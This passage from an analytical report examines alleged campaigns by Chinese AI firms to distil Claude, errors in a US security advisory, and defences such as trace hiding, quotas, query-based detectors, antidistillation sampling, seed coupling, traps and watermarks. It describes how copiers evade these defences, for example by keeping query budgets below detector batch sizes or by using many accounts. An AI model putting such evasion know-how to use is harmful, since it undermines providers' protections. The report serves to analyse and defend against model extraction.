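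| Anthropic, September | 190 million | 190 billion to 1.9 trillion | 380 GB to 3.8 TB |

Public datasets suggest that the upper half of this range fits complete reasoning examples. Guha and colleagues' 1.2 million examples contain about 10 billion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, or about 8,300 each. DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,355. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per example in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax together.

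For agent work, the lower end may be closer to what Claude wrote, because most of an exchange is usually input, which the customer already has. If a tenth of a 10,000-token exchange is output, the model wrote only 1,000 tokens.

Even the larger count is small next to a big provider's traffic. Google's APIs produced an estimated 4.6 trillion output tokens a day in October 2026, assuming a tenth of their tokens were output. At that rate they would produce the February total in 5 to 50 minutes and the September total in one to ten hours. Anthropic's daily output would be a better comparison, but the company hasn't published it. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or 3 to 30 billion tokens, less than 1% of the estimate for Google's APIs. A provider that watches only its total traffic would hardly notice a campaign of this size.

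The totals are also small compared with a pretraining corpus. Zhipu trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. The February total is 0.06% to 0.6% of that, and the September total is 0.7% to 7%.

The reported campaigns are large compared with the datasets that companies use after pretraining. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers a tenfold increase very reasonable. DeepSeek's published set for training R1's student models had 4.3 billion tokens. The February total is between four and 37 times the size of DeepSeek's set, so the companies could have discarded most of what they collected and still had a substantial dataset.

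### What the volume says about capability

Anthropic's two reports give none of the test scores needed to calculate what share of the gap was closed, and they don't compare the student models with one trained without Claude's answers. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved performance on programming, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it doesn't give the scores or the number of exchanges.

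That statement fits the published experiments, in which a thousand well-chosen examples could help a strong student model a lot. In the same experiments, the gain per example fell by a factor of more than 100 as one dataset grew, so 190 million exchanges didn't necessarily transfer twelve times as much as 16 million. Repeated requests for the same narrow skill would add the least.

The effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges is hard to judge from the count alone. In Interconnects, Lambert describes them as barely "scratching the surface" and predicts a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. Yet Guha and colleagues' student model had made about three-quarters of its eventual gain on AIME after 100,000 examples. These can both be true because the student was a 7-billion-parameter model with little training in reasoning, while DeepSeek had already built R1. DeepSeek also used some of its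 exchanges for grading and others to find acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Lambert's assessment predates the 12.1 million exchanges of July and does not necessarily apply to them.

### The advisory's dates

The advisory states that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek used twelve American models to train "their R1 and V3 models". Most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek first released V3 and R1.

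| Month | DeepSeek released | American companies released |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | |
| January 2025 | R1 | |
| February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 |
| March 2025 | V3, updated | |
| April 2025 | | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview |
| May 2025 | R1, updated | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | V3.2, experimental version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
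| December 2025 | V3.2 | |

The other four are GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". The first two are old enough to have contributed to the original R1. The last two aren't exact product names, but "Nano" probably means GPT-4.1 nano, which came out in April 2025, after R1. So at most three of the twelve could have contributed.

Later versions explain part of the discrepancy. If the agencies use "R1" and "V3" for whole series, the R1 update of May 2025 could have drawn on Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, and V3.2 could have drawn on everything in the list. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek can't have distilled them by the middle of that year. Either the reported period should run to the end of 2025 or some of the models don't belong in the list.

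The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro as a source for M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a month after M2. The dates would fit if the agencies meant M2.1, which came out after Gemini 3 Pro.

These errors don't refute the claim that DeepSeek ran a campaign, but they matter for the argument about where R1 came from. Interconnects recounts that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning traces from its models around the time of R1's release. OpenAI's only reasoning models at that time were the o1 series, which isn't in the agencies' list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't write a reasoning trace before they answer. The list therefore doesn't support the best-known accusation about the original R1.

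The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, which came out before at least eight of the twelve models. At $25 per million tokens, 4.3 billion tokens of answers would cost about $108,000, or 2% of $5.6 million, so the purchases would noticeably change the total only if DeepSeek had bought far more than that. The figure could never include what an American company spent developing the teacher.

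The agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is doubtful. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot released K3 37 days later, on July 16. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert concludes from this timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could have done some late fine-tuning in five weeks, but Anthropic's own account of Moonshot's campaign doesn't support the claim either. It doesn't mention Fable in connection with Moonshot, and in the period it describes in detail, the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Opus models.

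The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b. Anyone may download that model, so training on its answers takes nothing from behind a query interface.

### The replies

The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations a deliberate attack on the progress of the country's AI industry, and China's foreign ministry called them smears, as Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

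In July, after the first American accusations about K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to the translators' summary of its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that in September the ministry again called the claims unfounded and accused the United States of politicising a normal technical and commercial issue. The ministry also threatened to retaliate against any measures that suppress Chinese companies.

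The second line has some force, since American companies do distil their own models, but it doesn't address the complaint that a competitor distilled them without permission. The denial is as hard to check as the accusation, because the account records are not public.

Some Chinese models have publicly introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's text, which teaches a model common phrases along with everything else. This suggests that Claude's answers were in the training data, but it doesn't show how many, and a model could also pick up such phrases from public web pages.

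DeepSeek admitted less in its R1 paper than its critics suggest. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 by distillation and that its own paper described using external data. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train its base model included answers from OpenAI models, but collecting pages that other people have published is different from sending millions of requests to a competitor. DeepSeek used the 804,745 examples described in the same paper to train smaller models on R1's answers, so they aren't evidence of copying from an American model either.

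### How much distillation explains

Anthropic's February report attributes the rapid progress of the three companies "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic uses this to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. According to MyInd's *Anthropic alleges a massive distillation scheme by Chinese AI firms using Claude*, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, made the weaker claim that distillation is part of the reason for the rapid progress of Chinese models.

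Two writers on machine learning think the effect is smaller. Lambert wrote in February that the answers could meaningfully improve a model's later training but were not "a crucial factor" in what these companies can do. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls the effect "oversold" and doubts that losing access would slow the Chinese companies much.

Beren and Lambert both accept that distillation works. Beren describes answers from frontier models as an efficient way to give a model its first reasoning ability, and Lambert expects massive gains when a company has no method of its own for training a skill. They disagree with the security agencies about what would have happened without those answers.

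Lambert argues that distillation's role is declining because of how companies now train their best models. Fine-tuning comes early and teaches the model to imitate good examples, which another company's model can supply. In the reinforcement learning that follows, most of the computation goes to generating the model's own attempts, which the other model's answers can't replace. As companies spend more on this stage, the earlier imitation accounts for less of the final performance. Lambert still sees a use for distillation when a company enters a new field, and gives the example of a physics test on which American models are far ahead.

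But a teacher can contribute to reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts, and Anthropic reports that several of the accused companies used Claude as a grader. Lambert replies that such grading is messy, which is plausible, though he offers no measurements. He also says the number of samples was very small. That fits the February count for DeepSeek much better than the millions of exchanges in September, although Anthropic doesn't say how many of those were for grading.

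In the Qwen 32B experiment, reinforcement learning alone produced about 45% of the gain from distillation, which supports both sides to some extent. Access to a teacher more than doubled the student's gain, but the student was a mid-sized model, and a company that trains a model with trillions of parameters can afford much more reinforcement learning. R1, the teacher in that experiment, owed much of its own reasoning ability to reinforcement learning.

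Distillation may help a developer more by saving time and computation than by improving the final model. The Olmo 3 project used millions of hours of chip time to produce good training examples. A Chinese company that can't get enough chips can pay an American provider to do this work, so Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power. If so, the number of months the student's developer saved would be a better measure of the damage than a count of tokens, but nobody has estimated it from the campaign data.

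Recent test scores are inconclusive. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in the ranking of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and three below Claude Opus 5.5. Outscoring some of the leading American models probably took more than imitation. But distilled models have outscored their teachers on single tests before, and Lambert thinks that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the American ones than they are.

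The dependence probably differs from company to company. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's), predicts that a complete end to distillation would be a temporary setback for some companies. Independent developers would suffer most, and large technology companies least, because they have plenty of their own data. By that reasoning, Alibaba should need Claude's answers less than Moonshot does, yet Anthropic counted more than six times as many exchanges from Alibaba as from Moonshot.

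## Choosing protections against copying by customers

An output limit can't stop a customer from collecting answers to train a student model. Withholding log-probabilities can't either, because the text alone is enough for distillation. The provider can still show less of each answer, check who its customers are, look for copying in the traffic, or change the answers. Zhao and colleagues list the balance between security and usefulness among the open problems of such defences. A provider therefore has to know how much less a student model would learn and how much worse the service would become for honest customers. Copiers adapt to protections, so experiments in which the copier doesn't know about the protection usually overstate how well it works.

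### Hiding the reasoning trace

Providers often omit the reasoning trace or show only a high-level summary, as *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) notes. This removes the most valuable training material for reasoning, as Guha and colleagues showed when their student model performed poorly with shortened traces.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared this protection with several others. Jiang collected Qwen3-14B's answers to 10,000 questions, applied each protection to them, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on each version. The last column gives the teacher's score under each protection, which is what honest users would get.

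| Protection | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Answers cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Working removed, only the result shown | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Removing the working from answers was the only protection that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that it matters less for programs because the code itself contains the reasoning. Paraphrasing answers and giving wrong ones hurt honest users more than they hurt the student model.

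Jiang ran the teacher without a separate reasoning trace, so the protection removed the explanation that users normally see, and the 12.6% doesn't measure the effect of hiding a trace. Deleting the working from a finished answer still shouldn't change the result, so either the software often deleted the result as well, or the test made the model answer without any working. If the software deleted results, the student trained on damaged answers, and its 31.4% overstates the protection.

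The experiment also has a weak baseline. In Guha and colleagues' work, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 70.8% on this mathematics test before any further training. Jiang's student scored 67.8% after training on unprotected answers, so it may have learned no mathematics from the teacher. If so, the fact that paraphrasing did not lower its score is little evidence of how paraphrasing would affect a student that was learning.

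Hiding the trace makes it harder for honest users to check how the model reached an answer or to find out why it went wrong. They still get the answer and any explanation that comes with it, so of the protections here, this one probably inconveniences them least. A provider can test it by distilling its own model into an open student twice, once with the traces and once with only the visible text. If both students improve about equally, hiding the traces achieves little.

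### Identity checks and quotas

Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most commonly used to set up fraudulent accounts. Stricter checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive to create, but they also delay real students, researchers and founders, who may have few documents to prove who they are.

A quota limits what each account can collect. In the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each. Even a quota of 1,000 requests per account for the whole campaign wouldn't have stopped an account with average use, although some accounts probably sent far more than others.

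Quotas and identity checks work better together, because a quota forces a copying campaign to use more accounts and identity checks make each account more expensive. With a quota of 10,000 requests a month per account, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba over three months would have required about 5,000 accounts. Getting that many is feasible, since Anthropic found a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

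Quotas are even less useful against someone collecting a small, targeted dataset. To keep one account from collecting 1,000 answers in a month, the provider would have to cap it at 33 requests a day. A software agent that takes 30 turns would use nearly all of that on one task. A small company whose support chatbot answers five messages per conversation would run out during its seventh conversation of the day. Ordinary businesses send far more requests than a copier needs for a narrow skill, so any quota that stopped the copier would be too low for them.

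If these controls are failing, the provider may see more new accounts, each within its quota, while total demand for a particular skill stays the same.

### Detecting copying in the traffic

A single request from a copier may look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful, well-reasoned data analysis, which any business might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Anthropic has built tools to find such patterns, but its announcement doesn't include their detection or false-alarm rates.

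Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, measured both rates for a detector that examines only the text of the queries. Software turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can calculate how similar two queries are. The detector then compares a batch of 1,500 incoming queries with batches of past honest traffic:

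distance = (average similarity within the incoming batch) + (average similarity within the honest batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two batches)

If the average similarity is 0.6 both within each batch and between the batches, the distance is zero. If the similarity between the batches is only 0.5, the distance is 0.2. The detector raises an alarm when the distance is larger than 95% of the distances between pairs of honest batches, so the provider needs no examples of copying to set it up.

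The researchers tested 14 combinations of copying queries and honest queries, mostly from public datasets such as film reviews, news articles and chatbot conversations.

| Share of the batch that is copying | Batches with an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The mixed batches represent the traffic a provider sees when it monitors many accounts together. Another method that the researchers adapted caught 70.5% of the batches with 5% copying, but also flagged 14.2% of the honest ones.

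The detector needs a lot of traffic. On five of the combinations, it caught 74.4% of 1,500-query batches with 5% copying, but only 1.2% of 100-query batches with the same share. The smallest budget in the experiments on copying a model's grading ability was about 300 queries, so a copier with that budget would have finished before filling a 1,500-query batch.

The false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 0.3% in a real service. In each combination, the honest test queries came from the same source as the honest reference queries, so film reviews were compared with other film reviews. If a provider used its average traffic as the reference, a law firm's queries would look unusual every month because most customers don't ask about contracts. Honest traffic also changes over time, for example when a new product becomes popular.

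The reference traffic, which is supposed to be honest, can itself contain copying queries. When these made up 5% of it, the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7%. The provider would notice this quickly, because the detector would start flagging customers the provider knows well. Missed copying produces no such signal, so the provider has to send its own copying traffic through the detector from time to time.

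### When copiers are rare

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of them run by copiers, and every account sends one batch of 1,500 queries a month. Suppose too that the detector performs as well as it did in the study, catching every copier and flagging 0.3% of batches from honest customers.

| | Accounts | Flagged in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Copiers | 100 | 100 |
| Honest customers | 999,900 | about 3,000 |

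About 97% of the flagged accounts are honest, even though the detector flags only three in a thousand honest batches. If there were 10,000 copiers, the detector would still flag almost 3,000 honest accounts, but 77% of flagged accounts would belong to copiers. To work out how likely a flagged customer is to be guilty, a provider therefore needs an estimate of how common copying is as well as the detector's published rates.

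The error rate applies to each batch rather than each account, so large customers face a greater risk of false alarms. A company that sends 150,000 queries a month fills 100 batches and, if the errors are independent, has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm that month. About 35,000 of the smaller honest accounts would also get one over a year.

Waiting for two alarms in a row would reduce the number of falsely flagged accounts to about nine, again if the errors are independent. But the law firm's traffic is unusual for a lasting reason, so a second alarm adds little evidence against it. Payment records and network addresses are more useful because they don't depend on what the customer asks about.

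### Answers that teach less

Some researchers have tried to produce answers that people can use but a student model can't learn much from. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the server picks each token. They use a small substitute for the unknown student, called a proxy, to estimate how much training on a token would damage a student's performance. The server then picks token *v* with a probability proportional to

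exp(log *p*(*v*) / τ + λ · Δ(*v*))

Here *p*(*v*) is the model's normal probability, τ is the temperature, Δ(*v*) is the estimated damage, and λ is the weight the provider chooses to give that damage. Suppose the temperature is 1 and two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λ · Δ is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second, their probabilities become 43% and 57%, so the token that is worse for a student is now the more likely one.

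The team tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher could still answer 70% of the questions correctly when training on its traces left the student with a lower score than before. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

This would also make the model worse for honest users. In the paper's sample answers, a milder setting left the teacher at 82% accuracy, so the stronger one seems to lower accuracy by at least 12 percentage points. Much of the damage also doesn't show up in accuracy. At a setting with about 71% accuracy, the model begins one trace about a painter's sales by repeating the word "fiber" several times and refusing to help with sales calculations, then solves the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit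 Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also reports traces that switched languages or contained malformed fragments, and argues that tests should measure readability as well as accuracy. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, warn that such traces erode users' trust even when the final answers are right. They propose removing influential but redundant sentences instead, so that the trace stays readable.

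In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) alter answers only for accounts that a detector has flagged, so most users are unaffected. The server changes the style of those answers by adding a fixed set of values to the model's internal state while it writes. The model may fill its answer with jargon, digress, or follow a wrong approach before correcting itself. The style varies from one request to the next.

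In tests with four students, training on answers in the altered style lowered accuracy in mathematics by roughly 6% to 12%, while the teacher's accuracy changed little. The effect on multiple-choice questions was much smaller. The students' accuracy dropped noticeably only when at least 75% of their training answers had the altered style. At 50% or less, they did about as well as with normal answers. The detector therefore has to catch most of a copier's requests for the protection to have a noticeable effect. Even then, a student that loses a tenth of its accuracy may be worth having.

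A provider can't see what happens when a copier trains on altered answers. If the copier keeps buying them, the protection may have failed, or the copier may not have noticed it yet. The only reliable check is for the provider to train its own student models on the altered answers.

### Making pooled answers repetitive

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make answers less useful to a copier with many accounts without altering them for anyone who uses only one. The method changes how the server picks its random seed.

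The server sorts each request by topic and counts how many requests on that topic the account has sent. The topic and the count together determine the seed. Someone with one account gets a new seed every time, so the answers are as varied and as good as usual. But the fifth request about fractions gets the same seed on every account. If a copier asks similar questions from 50 accounts, many of the answers they pay for will be near-duplicates.

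In the simplest version of this protection, all the accounts receive identical outputs, so 50 accounts provide no more training material than one. The theoretical gap between a student model's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so the gap would be about seven times as large as with 50 accounts that received independent outputs.

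The effect was smaller in the language experiments, where the team assumed that the server would give similar requests the same seed only 70% of the time.

| Student and test | Before training | Normal answers | Coupled answers | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, school arithmetic | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, school arithmetic | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
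| Llama 8B, competition mathematics | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, competition mathematics | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| Qwen 7B, programming | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

These results come from the paper's table, since its text overstates the losses in school arithmetic. The students still made more than half the gains they would have made without the protection, so it makes copying less efficient but doesn't prevent it. It works best when many accounts ask about the same few topics, because a campaign that covers many subjects would produce fewer repeats.

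The main advantage of coupling seeds is that the provider doesn't have to decide who is a copier. Some honest customers would still get a worse service. Diao and colleagues give the example of academic groups that run large evaluations from many accounts, and recommend that providers offer them a separate service without coupled seeds. Employees with separate accounts at the same company might also notice that they keep getting similar answers.

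### Useless knowledge as bait

A provider could also waste a copier's requests. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a trap made of true but useless facts, such as obsolete medical theories and forgotten classification systems. Planting false facts would be riskier, because an honest user who saw one might believe it.

The trap depends on the copying software picking its next questions from terms in earlier answers. When a session looks suspicious, the server adds a mention of one of 1,500 useless topics to its answers. If the software asks about that topic, the answer mentions further useless topics, and so on. In one test, 90.5% of the queries after detection went to the trap.

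The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the teacher and gave the copier 500 queries. Across five tests in medicine, finance and law, the trap reduced the student's average agreement with the teacher from 44.0% of questions to 37.8%. The student's accuracy fell by at least as much. In medicine, the trap's effect shrank from 11.3 percentage points at 1,000 queries to 8.1 at 2,000, as the copier began to exhaust the trap.

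A campaign with millions of exchanges would use up such a small trap almost immediately. The trap also has almost no effect on a copier who works through a fixed list of questions, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with Gemini. But the provider can easily tell when the trap isn't working, because suspicious sessions will contain no questions about the useless topics.

At the chosen threshold of 0.6, the detector flagged none of 8,242 honest test questions, and at a lower one it flagged 4.2%. The first result is weak evidence about long sessions, because the detector assigns higher suspicion scores as a session goes on and the honest examples were separate exam questions. Dai and Dong also examined heavy honest users, and for some of them the top 5% of suspicion scores began at 0.57, just below the threshold. A medical student who spends an evening asking for definitions could plausibly cross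 it and start getting answers that mention the four humours, an obsolete medical theory.

### Marks that survive training

A provider can also put a statistical mark in its answers, which passes to any model trained on them. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half differently at each position, and the server slightly favours tokens from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count how often a text uses the favoured tokens.

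For example, if a suspected student was never trained on marked text, about 5,000 of every 10,000 tokens it writes should come from the favoured half. A count of 5,200 would be four standard deviations higher. If the tokens are independent, a count at least that high happens by chance about three times in 100,000. Unlike the watermark for stolen weights, this test needs only the student's text.

Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that such marks can survive fine-tuning, according to Diao and colleagues. Traces of the mark remained detectable in the student model even when only a small part of its training data carried it. Antidistillation fingerprinting, a 2026 method by Xu and colleagues, is designed specifically to leave such a trace.

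Most marks change the model's choice of words, so they can make its answers worse. Dai and Dong compared their trap with an older watermark that reduced accuracy for honest users by 4.8%, more than any other defence they tested. The watermark lowered the student's agreement with the teacher by less than one percentage point, as expected of a method meant to identify copies rather than prevent them.

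A mark would let a neutral outside expert with the key test a suspected model in the present dispute. But a positive result shows only that marked text was in the training data, and that text may have come from public web pages. The provider would still need its account records to show that a particular company had gathered the answers itself. A negative result is even harder to interpret, because an innocent model and a copy that has lost the mark would both test negative.

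### The agencies' advice and the misjudged customer

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies take three immediate actions: detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share information with one another.

To detect copying, the agencies suggest looking for accounts with far more usage than expected for their subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large company. A legitimate start-up would show the same signs on the day it launched a popular product.

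Sharing information makes sense because a campaign spread over several companies may look small to each of them. The agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to compare what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. But a false suspicion can follow an honest customer from one company to the next. If the second company is suspicious only because the first one was, its suspicion isn't independent evidence.

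The most troubling recommendation is the second, in which the agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to make copying less worthwhile. With the figures from the example above, a provider that did this automatically would give altered answers to about 30 honest customers for every copier. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not measure the harm to honest customers who receive altered answers.

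A software company that received altered answers might find that its product had become slower and less reliable, and spend weeks looking for a fault in its own code. If it paid by the token, as many customers do, it would also pay more for answers that digress or start with a wrong approach. A research group that tests models for safety sends thousands of similar prompts, much as someone copying the model does. If it received altered answers, it would publish findings about a version of the model that the public never uses.

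Ngo and Chattopadhyay prefer secretly worsening a copier's answers to banning the copier, because a ban warns the copier, who might otherwise keep spending money on poor data. But secrecy also prevents an honest customer from objecting, whereas a customer whose account is blocked knows about it and can appeal. Customers who learn that a provider secretly worsens some answers may also start to suspect this whenever the model makes an ordinary mistake.

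A provider that wants to alter answers should therefore have a person review each flagged account first, and keep a record so that it can inform and compensate customers it has misjudged. In the example, the detector flags 3,100 accounts a month, or about 140 per working day. A large provider can review that many, so it has little reason to leave the decision to the detector.
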